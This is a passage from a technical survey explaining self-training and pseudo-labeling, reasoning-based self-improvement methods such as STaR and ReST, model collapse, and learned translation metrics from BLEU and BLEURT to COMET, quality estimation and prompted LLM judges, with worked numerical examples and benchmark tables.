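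The filter now accepts its own labels for emails at least 0.5 away from the boundary. It labels every email up to 3.0 "ordinary" and every email from 5 upwards "spam". The new boundary is at 4.0, halfway between 3.0 and 5, and every email is on the correct side. After a few more rounds the boundary settles at 4.45, in the middle of the gap. If the emails had been spread evenly from 0 to 9, the nearest accepted emails would have been at 3.0 and 4.0, and the boundary would never have moved from 3.5.

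Self-training therefore depends on the assumption that examples in the same dense group usually have the same label, so the boundary belongs where examples are sparse. When this holds, confidence is a useful guide because most mistakes occur near the boundary. If the labels have little to do with how the examples cluster, unlabelled data may not help, and Amini and colleagues cite cases where it made no difference.

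### Two sources of evidence for one label

Self-training works better when a second kind of evidence can reveal the classifier's mistakes. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995), an early success with language, used such evidence to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a writer meant. Its main example was 7,538 unlabelled occurrences of "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory.

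He started with one clue for each sense. The program labelled "plant" as living if "life" appeared with it, and as a factory if "manufacturing" did. This labelled 82 occurrences as living and 106 as factories, and left 7,350 without a label. A classifier trained on the 188 labelled cases then found other clues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" or "employee" for the factory. The program used these to label more sentences, which supplied further clues. By the end, the phrase "plant growth" and a nearby "car" were among the strongest clues, and the two original words were no longer at the top of the list.

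The second kind of evidence came from whole documents. Yarowsky checked 37,232 hand-labelled examples and found that when an ambiguous word appeared more than once in a document, it had the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. The program could therefore correct labels that disagreed with the rest of the document. For example, it first labelled "plant" in "are protected by plant parts remaining from" as a factory, then changed the label because the word meant a living plant elsewhere in the document. Accuracy was above 96%, comparable to that of methods that needed hand-labelled training data.

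In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell generalized the use of two kinds of evidence into a method they called co-training. It requires two views of each example, such as an email's text and its sender's details. A separate classifier learns from each view, then produces pseudo-labels for the other to train on.

Agreement between the two filters is informative if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each filter correctly labels 90% of spam and 90% of other emails, and the two err independently. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 1 case out of 82, or about 1.2%. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every email and still be wrong 10% of the time.

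Haffari and Sarkar (2007), in *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm*, note that the theoretical guarantee for co-training requires this kind of independence, which real data often lacks. For example, an email that advertises medicine may mislead both a filter that reads the text and a filter that looks at the sender, for the same reason. Even so, Amini and colleagues report that co-training has worked in several applications where researchers had only one view and created two by splitting its features at random.

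### Noise added to the student

In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee applied a very simple form of pseudo-labeling to neural networks, in which the network's most confident answer becomes the label while the network is still training. This is a drawback on hard tasks, because the network's early answers have low accuracy and confidence. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, found that such methods worked less well on ImageNet, a standard test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They returned to using a separate teacher that had finished training.

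"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" used a teacher model trained on ImageNet's labelled images to label about 300 million other photographs. It discarded those with a confidence of 0.3 or less, mainly because they usually belonged to none of the categories. It then took up to 130,000 of the images with the highest confidence in each category, and duplicated images in categories that had too few. This gave 130 million images, 81 million of them unique. A student model at least as large as the teacher trained on these and the labelled images together, then became the teacher for the next round.

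A student that copies its teacher's soft labels perfectly has nothing left to learn from them. Xie and colleagues therefore made the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labeled clean images, and the student had to predict those labels from altered versions, for example shifted or with different brightness, while random parts of its network were switched off. The researchers chose alterations that don't change a photograph's category, so this training added information that the pseudo-labels don't contain.

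They tested the role of noise with a medium-sized network, using the same design for teacher and student:

| Training | Accuracy with 1.3 million unlabelled images | Accuracy with 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Self-training with a noisy student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Same, without altering the student's unlabelled images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Same, without any noise on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
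| Noise in the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without noise, the gain disappeared with the smaller set and fell from 1.1 to 0.3 points with the larger one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the remaining gain came from the randomness of training itself.

Xie and colleagues' largest network scored 85.5% when trained on labelled images alone. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 87.6%, 88.1% and then 88.4%, a record at the time. The last gain may not come entirely from repetition, because the third round also used twice as many unlabelled images per labelled one. Accuracy rose much more on ImageNet-A, a collection of especially difficult photographs, from 49.6% to 83.7%. Xie and colleagues call the approach knowledge expansion, in contrast to the compression that distillation was invented for.

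### Confirmation bias

Self-training can also make a model more certain of its mistakes, which researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose a spam filter labels 10,000 emails, 4,000 of the labels pass the confidence threshold, and 95% of those are right. Then 200 wrong labels enter the training data, and how much harm they do depends on how they are distributed among the emails.

If the 200 mistakes are scattered, any group of similar emails has about 19 right labels for each wrong one. For such a group, the usual loss is smallest when the new filter gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. That is slightly too low, but the filter's top answer is still correct. A network large enough to memorise individual emails could do worse.

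Suppose all 200 mistakes are pharmacy newsletters that the filter labeled as spam. If 210 such newsletters passed the threshold, 10 were labeled correctly. The original human-labeled data includes 5 more with correct labels, so 200 of the 215 examples (93%) are wrong, and the new filter learns to label pharmacy newsletters as spam with a confidence of about 0.93. If another 300 had fallen just short of the threshold, they now pass too. The number of wrong labels grows from 200 to about 500, even though the filter's overall accuracy on accepted emails looked excellent at the start. Amini and colleagues describe this as a snowball effect.

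Self-training on the emails on a number line can go wrong in the same way. If the two labelled emails had been at 2 and 9, the first boundary would have been at 5.5, inside the group of spam. The filter would have labelled the spam at 5 as ordinary and put its next boundary halfway between 5 and 6, which is 5.5 again. The boundary would not have moved to the gap between the groups, because the filter had already labelled emails on both sides of the gap as ordinary.

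Nothing in the procedure corrects this, for a mathematical reason. Haffari and Sarkar show that a variant of Yarowsky's algorithm reduces a bound on a form of cross-entropy between the labels and the model's predictions, where an unlabelled example counts as evenly split between the options. With ordinary cross-entropy, an email to which the filter assigns a 90% probability of being spam contributes about 1.20 while unlabelled and about 0.11 once the filter labels it spam, whether or not that label is correct. Only the original labels provide information about the correct answers, so the model's labels can become very inaccurate for a group of examples that the original ones barely cover. A second view or a document's majority sense can help because it may contradict the classifier's label.

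### Answers that pass a check

A confidence threshold is harder to use when a language model writes text than when a classifier chooses from a fixed list of options. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, and the probability of any one wording is tiny. Researchers therefore had the model write answers, checked them in some other way and trained the model on the ones that passed.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used known answers to choose which of a model's outputs to train it on. They gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples in its prompt and had it reason step by step through 9,741 multiple-choice commonsense questions. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process, restarting fine-tuning from the original model each time. The model would have learned nothing from the questions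 it kept getting wrong, so for those they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

The model got 72.5% of the test questions right, compared with 60.0% when the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers without any reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large, reached 73.0% with direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 10.7% compared with 5.8%.

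Zelikman and colleagues point out that this procedure approximates reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers contribute nothing to training, just as if they had been deleted. Self-training is therefore close to the policy training in RLHF when examples are selected by checking their answers instead of by the model's confidence.

The check covered only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning could pass by luck. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest. With five options per question, it guesses another 12 correctly, so 12 of the 52 solutions it trains on (23%) have bad reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, the share would be 30 of 70 (43%). Zelikman and colleagues list yes-or-no questions as a limitation of the method. They also found that making the model's choices more random produced more right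 answers with wrong reasoning, and that on arithmetic problems the written working eventually became meaningless.

Known answers aren't always available. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had shown how to get better answers without them by sampling several solutions and taking the most common result. It also suggested using the votes to make training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. One of their examples asks what a family spends on a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two of the model's solutions arrive at $108, and a third, which leaves out the appetizer, arrives at $96. The two that agree go into the training data.

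The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question and trained the model on all those that reached the majority answer. On GSM8K, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. That is close to the 74.4% the original model reached by voting over 32 attempts, so much of the gain resembles distillation from an ensemble of the model's own attempts. But accuracy with voting also rose, to 82.1%, which copying the old votes wouldn't explain. Accuracy also improved on six other tests that had supplied no training questions.

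Voting works because chance mistakes lead to many different wrong answers, while correct solutions reach the same one. But a mistake that the model makes most of the time wins the vote and enters the training data. Huang and colleagues found that wrong majorities on GSM8K tended to have fewer votes. Since they kept only the solutions that gave the majority answer, those cases also contributed fewer training examples. This is reassuring for arithmetic, but it probably wouldn't hold for a question on which the model has a consistent prejudice.

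### Reinforced self-training

Two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word, so translation has no single right answer and no obvious way to pick one by vote. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used a learned metric, Metric X, which scores a translation using only the source sentence. ReST alternates between two stages. In the Grow stage, the model translates each training sentence many times and the metric scores the results. In the Improve stage, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. The researchers repeat this stage with higher thresholds, from 0.7 up to as much as 0.99, where 1 is the best score.

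On a German-to-English test, ordinary training gave an average score of 70.9 out of 100. Adding the model's translations without any filter raised the score to 71.9. Four Improve steps with rising thresholds raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow stage followed by three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Most of the gain thus came from selection rather than from the extra text.

Human raters also preferred every version of ReST to the ordinary model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the metric's. They rated one Grow stage best, even though a second raised the metric further. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the model was over-optimised for the metric, which can happen with a learned metric but not with a list of correct answers.

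*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) avoided that weakness by returning to problems with checkable answers. Its version, ReST-EM, graded competition mathematics against known answers and code with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a classic statistical procedure that alternates in the same way between weighting possible explanations and refitting a model to them.

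The researchers sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for a larger one. In programming, it rose by 5.6 and 6.4 points. The model's own solutions were better training data than human ones, even when the researchers used one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so problems. This may be because the model's solutions were closer to what it would normally write.

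More rounds did not always help. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on new programming problems fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect that the programming model, which had only 2,342 training problems, had overfitted, meaning that it had learned those problems instead of how to program. In mathematics, with 7,500 training problems, three rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem.

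### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make a model worse, even when none of the text is wrong. Samples from a model tend to miss some of the rare things in its training data, so a second model trained on those samples gets fewer of them, and a third model trained on the second's samples gets even fewer. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in 2023 and again in *Nature* in 2024.

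In a simple statistical version, we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to their average and variance, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The variance of each sample, measured around its own average, is expected to be 99% of the variance of the curve it came from. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, even though each step is reasonable.

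A common reply is that developers can keep the original data. If the 100 original numbers stay in the pool and each round replaces the previous samples with 100 new ones from the latest curve, the expected variance settles at about 99.7% of the original sample's, because each new curve is still fitted partly to the original numbers. Gulcehre and colleagues kept human translations in ReST's training data for this reason.

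Singh and colleagues left out the human solutions but restarted every round from the same base model, which had learned from human text. Their check also brought in information from outside the model, which the samples in the bell-curve example lack. They found no major decline on 23 other difficult tasks. The trained model was also more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in K attempts, for every K they tried, so it hadn't simply become better at repeating a few solutions. But its advantage was usually largest for a single attempt. Huang and colleagues also saw a sign of narrowing. After self-training, voting over their model's answers worked best at a sampling temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, and they believe this is because the answers had become less varied.

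Self-training therefore seems able to avoid collapse for a few rounds if it has a reliable check and stays anchored in human data. These experiments are weaker evidence about long chains of models that learn from each other's unfiltered text.

### Newer checks

Later methods mostly changed what happens to the answers after the model writes them. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists more than half a dozen methods based on STaR, including rStar-Math, which greatly improved small models' performance in mathematics in 2025. STaR discards wrong solutions, but V-STaR uses them along with the right ones to train a second model, a verifier, which then helps choose among new answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V-STaR improved accuracy in mathematics and programming by 4% to 17% over earlier methods.

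Researchers still use STaR as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it as putting accuracy first, often making calibration much worse. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The claim is plausible, since a model that trains only on successful answers sees no examples of justified doubt. Calibration also matters for AI feedback that uses soft labels, because a judge's probability of 0.9 is useful only if judgments with that probability are right about 90% of the time.

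Most of these checks still need a known answer or a test. *Re-ReST* (2024), which has a second model revise an agent's failed attempts, needs correct feedback during training and describes this as an obstacle to wider use. It also warns that self-training can amplify a model's biases. When no known answer or test is available, a language model can do the checking. *ReST meets ReAct* used this kind of AI feedback to train an agent on its own earlier attempts at looking up information to answer complicated questions.

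*SSR-Zero* (2025) removes the separate judge as well. A translation model scores its own translations from 0 to 100, without a human reference, and the score divided by 100 becomes its reward. This brings back the original risk of self-training, because the same error that causes a mistranslation may also cause the model to give it a high score. The strongest version also used a score from the learned metric COMET, which compares the translation with a human one.

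## Learned metrics: models trained to grade text

ReST and SSR-Zero used learned metrics, which predict how people would rate a text, to train translation models. These metrics were originally meant only for evaluation, because a developer who changes a system every day can't wait for people to rate each new version.

### Why counting shared words stopped working

For many years the usual substitute for human ratings was BLEU, the count of shared phrases, which dates from 2002. Suppose the reference is "The doctor was late because of the snow", and two systems translate the original sentence like this:

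- The doctor was early because of the snow.
- Snow delayed the physician.

The first translation gets the main fact wrong and the second gets it right. BLEU counts how many of a translation's single words and runs of two, three and four words also appear in the reference. The first translation shares 7 of its 8 words, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 runs of four. Its basic score is the geometric mean of these fractions, 0.5. The second shares 2 of its 4 words and no pairs, so its basic score is 0 even before BLEU's penalty for short translations.

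Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these accidents average out. BLEU was also more useful when systems were bad, because garbled sentences lose both the meaning and the matching phrases. Good systems may choose different but equally correct words, which BLEU penalises, or make small mistakes like "early", which remove few matching phrases. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, cite several studies in which BLEU and ROUGE, a similar count for summaries, agreed poorly with human judgments, especially when the systems were about equally good.

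### The first scorers trained on ratings

Counting shared words works particularly badly for scoring dialogue, because two good replies to the same question may have no words in common. In 2017, Ryan Lowe and colleagues trained a model called ADEM on people's ratings of chatbot replies. It predicted a rating from the conversation so far, the chatbot's reply and a reply written by a person.

Translation researchers had a regular supply of ratings from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has people rate the output of competing systems. WMT also runs a competition for metrics that reproduce those ratings, and developers can train new metrics on the ratings from earlier years. One entry in 2018 was RUSE, by Hiroki Shimanaka and colleagues. It used models trained on other tasks to turn the translation and the reference into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's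 meaning. A small network then learned to predict the human rating from the embeddings.

WMT researchers often measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of translation pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people did, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. On the 2018 ratings, Sellam and colleagues report an average tau of 28.6 (out of 100) for RUSE and 22.8 for a version of BLEU that scores single sentences. If there are no ties, RUSE agreed with people on about 64% of pairs and BLEU on about 61%.

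BERTScore, which doesn't train on ratings, reached 32.9. It matches the words of a translation to those of the reference by comparing embeddings that depend on context, so "physician" can match "doctor". Its score suggests that a good language model helped more than RUSE's training on ratings. The obvious next step was to combine a good language model with training on ratings.

### BLEURT: a judge that learned from other judges

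Sellam and colleagues started from BERT, a Google language model that had learned to fill in words missing from a text. BERT processes the reference and the translation together and computes a vector v for the pair. A single linear layer turns the vector into a predicted rating:

ŷ = W · v + b

Training on human ratings adjusts W, b and the parameters of BERT itself to reduce the squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)²

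Here y_i is the human rating of translation i and N is the number of rated translations. If people rated a translation 0.7 and the model predicts 0.4, that translation adds 0.09 to the sum.

Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 human ratings to train on for the 2017 test, and these covered systems from earlier years. A metric that has learned to tell terrible translations from mediocre ones may not be able to tell good ones from excellent ones. They therefore added a training stage before the human ratings, using 1.8 million segments of text from Wikipedia. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of these segments by masking some words and having BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random.

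Nobody rated these sentences. BLEURT instead learned to predict nine targets for each pair of original and altered sentence:

| Target | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| BLEU | A formula that counts shared phrases |
| ROUGE | A formula that counts shared phrases |
| BERTScore | Embeddings from BERT |
| Four back-translation scores | Translation models for English with French and with German |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other | A BERT classifier fine-tuned for this task |
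| Whether back-translation produced the altered sentence | A record of how the researchers made it |

To compute a back-translation score, one model translates the original sentence into French, and a second gives the probability of translating that French into the altered sentence. The target is the logarithm of this probability, divided by the altered sentence's number of tokens, so a ten-token sentence with a log-probability of −6 has a target of −0.6. A sentence that keeps the meaning of the original should usually score higher than one that changes it.

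Eight of the nine targets were therefore judgements by formulas or models, and six came from trained neural networks, so a model for grading text was already learning from machine judgements in 2020. The classifier for implication and contradiction supplied a probability for each of three answers, which made this part of the training distillation with soft labels. BLEURT was still trained on people's ratings afterwards, and Sellam and colleagues also used ratings to choose the weight of each target.

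The extra stage of training on synthetic data helped. On the 2017 ratings, averaged over seven languages translated into English, sentence BLEU had a tau of 32.4, while BLEURT had 59.8 without the synthetic data and 62.5 with it. Most of the improvement over BLEU therefore came from BERT and the human ratings. A smaller version of BLEURT gained more from the synthetic data, rising from 56.8 to 61.0, which is higher than the larger model scored without it. On the 2019 test, where ratings were plentiful (147,691 training records), the larger model gained only 0.6 points.

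Another experiment is more relevant to AI feedback, where the policy keeps improving and the judge has to grade answers that may be better than any it trained on. Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT mostly on badly rated translations and tested it on highly rated ones. Without the synthetic stage, its agreement with people fell below that of BERTScore, and below that of sentence BLEU when the training data was more extreme. With the synthetic stage, it stayed ahead of both until the most extreme setting, which used 11.9% of the original training records. Even so, every metric, including BLEURT with the synthetic stage, agreed less with people as the test translations got better.

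The quality of the machine judgements also mattered. BERTScore, the implication classifier and the back-translation scores improved BLEURT, while BLEU and ROUGE made it slightly worse. Sellam and colleagues still kept those two metrics because they might help on other tasks.

### COMET: scores and rankings

BLEURT could grade only English text and did not use the sentence being translated. *COMET*, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) at the translation company Unbabel, addressed both limits. Its metric's inputs are the source sentence, the machine translation (the "hypothesis") and the reference.

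An encoder model pretrained on text in many languages processes each of the three texts separately, computing a vector for every token at each of its layers. COMET takes a weighted average over the layers, with weights learned in training, and then a plain average over the tokens. The resulting vectors, one per text, are called s, h and r.

The version called the estimator combines the vectors in a way borrowed from RUSE:

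x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and |h−r| contains the size of each difference. If h is (0.8, 0.1) and r is (0.7, 0.9), then |h−r| is (0.1, 0.8), so the texts are close on the first number and far apart on the second. A small network turns x into a score, and training reduces the squared error, as in BLEURT.

Rei and colleagues trained two estimators, each on a different kind of human judgement. For HTER, a person corrects the machine translation, and the score is the number of edits relative to the length of the text. The HTER estimator was trained on 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences. For MQM, trained annotators mark each error as minor, major or critical, with weights of 1, 5 and 10, and the score is based on the weighted total relative to sentence length. The MQM estimator had only 12,000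 examples, all from customer support chats.

The other version, the ranker, trains on pairs. Each example contains a source s, a reference r, a better translation h⁺ and a worse one h⁻. The loss uses the distance d between vectors:

L = max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

This triplet loss moves the better translation towards the source and the reference and the worse one away from them, until the gap between the two distances is at least ε. If ε is 1, and the better translation is 2.0 from the reference and the worse one 2.4, the second term is 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6. If the better translation stays at 2.0, the term falls to zero once the worse one is at least 3.0 from the reference, and the pair then no longer affects training through that term.

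To grade a single translation, the ranker computes f, the harmonic mean of the translation's distances to the source and the reference, and gives a score of 1/(1 + f). With distances of 3 and 2, f is 2.4 and the score is about 0.29.

These are some of the results on the WMT ratings for 2019, again as Kendall's tau but on a scale up to 1:

| Metric | English to Czech | English to Russian | German to English |
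|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.364 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.190 |
| BLEURT (large) | – | – | 0.174 |
| COMET estimator, HTER | 0.524 | 0.539 | 0.185 |
| COMET estimator, MQM | 0.537 | 0.615 | 0.207 |
| COMET ranker | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.202 |

For German to English, BLEU picked the better translation in about 53% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. COMET's ranker picked it in about 60% of pairs, and in about 80% for English to Czech. The ranker beat the estimators on seven of the eight translation directions out of English, partly because it had trained on WMT pairs from 2017 and 2018, while the estimators had trained on other kinds of text and judgement. The MQM estimator did about as well as the HTER estimator with a fourteenth of the data, which suggests that careful ratings can make up for having fewer of them.

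Including the source also helped. Rei and colleagues trained one ranker with the source and one without it, both only on translations out of English. When they tested the two on German to English, the first had a tau of 0.542 and the second 0.390. English was only ever the source language in training, so only the first ranker's training inputs included English sentences.

### How close the ranker is to a reward model

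COMET's ranker and the reward models in RLHF both learn from examples that pair a context with a better and a worse text. Both approaches had been published by 2020, and neither field invented grading by comparison. *FiRE* (2026), which evaluates translations by ranking them, cites a 2007 workshop paper that also treated translation evaluation as ranking.

The losses handle disagreement differently. Suppose 60% of people prefer translation A to translation B. Under the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, the best gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95% prefer A, it is about 2.94, so the gap reflects the strength of the preference. Under a triplet loss with a single fixed text to measure from, the best gap is ε in both cases, because any majority pushes the translations apart until the loss for the majority's choice reaches zero. A triplet loss can teach a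 model which text is better, but it discards most of the information in a soft label such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

WMT's organisers had also removed the hardest comparisons from the data COMET trained on. Raters scored each translation separately from 0 to 100, and the organisers made pairs from the scores, leaving out any pair less than about 25 points apart. In RLHF, labellers usually compare the texts directly, and pairs of similar quality stay in the data.

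The ranker's need for a reference is a larger obstacle to using it as a reward. In RLHF, the policy answers new prompts that have no reference answers. Even if they did, similarity to a reference would be a poor standard for a request like "write me a poem about my cat", which has many good answers that don't resemble each other. A reward model learns to score an answer given only the prompt.

Translation researchers have since adopted this design. Tan and Monz (2025) treat translation evaluation as reward modelling in their metric ReMedy, which learns from pairs because individual ratings are noisy and inconsistent. They report the best accuracy yet on WMT data from 2022 to 2024, both for ranking systems and for scoring single segments. *PEAR* (2026) instead compares two translations of the same source and predicts which is better and by how much. Its training penalises the metric if swapping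 the translations doesn't reverse the sign of the prediction. It beat metrics that used the same base models and data but scored one translation at a time.

### Quality estimation: grading without a reference

Translation researchers use the term "quality estimation" for scoring a translation without a reference. Its original use was practical. A company that has just translated a customer's message has no human translation to compare it with, but wants to know whether to send the message or have somebody check it first. Early systems often predicted HTER, which is in effect how much work the checker would have to do.

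*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A quality estimation system should give this translation a low score, say 25%. Because the English is fluent, a system can detect the error only by comparing the translation with the Italian.

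CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that encodes the translation together with its source, won the WMT quality estimation task in 2022. Like COMET, it was trained on human ratings. At WMT25 Lavie and colleagues compared it with two metrics that were deliberately given less input, one only the translation and the other only the source. They measured how well each metric ranked translation systems using soft pairwise accuracy, on which a metric with no useful information would get roughly 0.5 and a perfect one 1. CometKiwi scored 0.526, the translation-only metric 0.572, and the source-only metric 0.509.

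This is a bad result for a metric that was among the best three years earlier. Although CometKiwi had access to the source, it showed no advantage on these texts over a check on the translation alone. That doesn't prove it ignores the source. A reward model could likewise learn what good answers usually look like without learning to check whether they answer the question.

A team from the University of Amsterdam tried to score translations without using human ratings. Its entry, UvA-MT, scored each translation by the average likelihood the team's own translation model gave to the tokens, after some adjustment to bring likelihood closer to quality. The team had also entered that model as a translator, so some of the translations UvA-MT scored were the model's own. UvA-MT scored 0.466 for ranking systems. Per-token scores in on-policy distillation also measure likelihood instead of quality.

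### Prompted judges against trained metrics

BLEURT, COMET and CometKiwi were all trained to grade using human ratings, whereas GEMBA prompts a general language model for a score, without such training. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, describe how the method developed. The first version prompted GPT models for a number. GEMBA-MQM prompted them to mark the errors in a translation and rate the severity of each, as MQM annotators do. GEMBA-v2 has GPT-4.1 mini score each segment ten times and combines the results to reduce random variation.

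MetricX is Google's family of trained metrics, one of which supplied the reward in ReST. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), the 2025 version starts from the language model Gemma 3 and is trained to predict scores using WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. GEMBA and MetricX both use large language models, and the main difference is that GEMBA gets its standard from an instruction, while MetricX learns it from years of ratings.

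WMT25 tested 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs. The table gives averages over the 14 pairs with reference translations. The first column of numbers is soft pairwise accuracy at ranking systems, and the second is accuracy at ranking translations of the same segment.

| Evaluator | Type | Ranking systems | Ranking translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
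| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap of short runs of letters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap of phrases | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The prompted judges ranked systems best, but GPT-4.1 ranked translations of a single segment poorly. One likely reason is that random errors cancel when a judge's scores are averaged over many segments. GEMBA-v2 did better on single segments with a smaller model, perhaps because it averages the scores from ten attempts at each one.

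More surprisingly, chrF and BLEU beat MetricX and COMET at ranking systems, after years in which trained metrics had looked clearly better. Lavie and colleagues had no firm explanation. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the segments were as long as paragraphs, and the languages were more varied than before. A metric trained on ratings of single news sentences may not work well under these conditions. Some translation systems had also optimised their output for the trained metrics, and leaving those systems out raised COMET-22's score from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed.

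By October 2026, when WMT met in Budapest, the prompted judges had pulled ahead on single segments too. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the official results for eight language pairs. For ranking systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 without references, compared with 0.862 for COMET-22, which had references, and 0.890 for chrF. On single segments, WMT measured how well differences between scores matched differences between human ratings. Gemini scored 0.736, COMET-22 0.610 and chrF 0.601. These segment figures aren't comparable with those of 2025 because WMT changed the measure. The references also differed. Professionals translated them from scratch in 2025, while WMT (2026) planned to correct machine translations or to generate and select references automatically.

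Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, gives Gemini 3.6 Flash a detailed list of error types to look for. It averaged 0.832 over the two measures, compared with 0.830 for Gemini's official entry. The language model apparently contributed far more than the rubric. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model with a GEMBA-style prompt, averaged only 0.697, below chrF.

However, a judge doesn't have to be one of the largest models. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters rank systems better than trained metrics do when prompted to give a score, mark errors and suggest corrections in a single pass. The WMT26 organisers seem to have reached a similar view, judging by the subtitle of their findings paper, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme.

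### What can go wrong when the score is used

Human raters are noisy too, so a metric can disagree with a rater and be right. Tencent's team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ten people hold different opinions while ten runs of TransRubric mostly repeat the same judgement, which can be wrong every time. Agreement with an expert-revised standard is a more useful measure. TransRubric picked the translation favoured by that standard in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. Three of the ten annotators did better than TransRubric, but the experts had started from the annotators' own scores, which may have favoured the annotators.

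Other evidence suggests that model judges and people may use different criteria. Kim and colleagues' FACET prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times, for fluency, for accuracy and for consistent names and terms, and adds up the severity of the errors. It ranked human corrections of machine translations first, with an average rank of 1.3 among about 30 systems. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machines. These translations may have been less polished, but a judge without a reference translation may also penalise a translation for departing from the structure of the source, as good translators often do. Human ratings weren't yet available to test these explanations.

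Using several metrics is only a partial remedy. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combines trained metrics with LLM judges because some translation systems had been tuned to the metrics. It warns that trained metrics tend to agree with one another, so they may share the same mistakes, and that developers may have tuned systems to the LLM judges as well. It still considers human evaluation indispensable.

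The scores are also least reliable for languages with little training data, such as Bhojpuri and Maasai, where developers have the fewest human raters to use instead. Lavie and colleagues' collection of deliberately difficult tests revealed further weaknesses, including gender bias and good scores for fluent text unrelated to the source.

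## Rewards from other models before large language models

Researchers trained text generators on other models' scores before they tried BLEURT as a reward. From 2016 on, these scores came from translation models, language models, detectors of machine-written text and classifiers of logical implication. By 2018, researchers had trained some of the scoring models on human ratings, much as reward models are trained in RLHF.

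### Why a score for a whole sentence needs reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a tiny change to the model's parameters produces a tiny change in the loss. If the change raises the probability of the right next word from 0.60 to 0.61, the loss falls slightly, and training can continue in that direction. A score for a finished sentence doesn't reflect such a change directly, because the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities and the scorer receives only the words. A sentence containing "doctor" gets the same score whether the model gave "doctor" a probability of 0.60 or 0.61.

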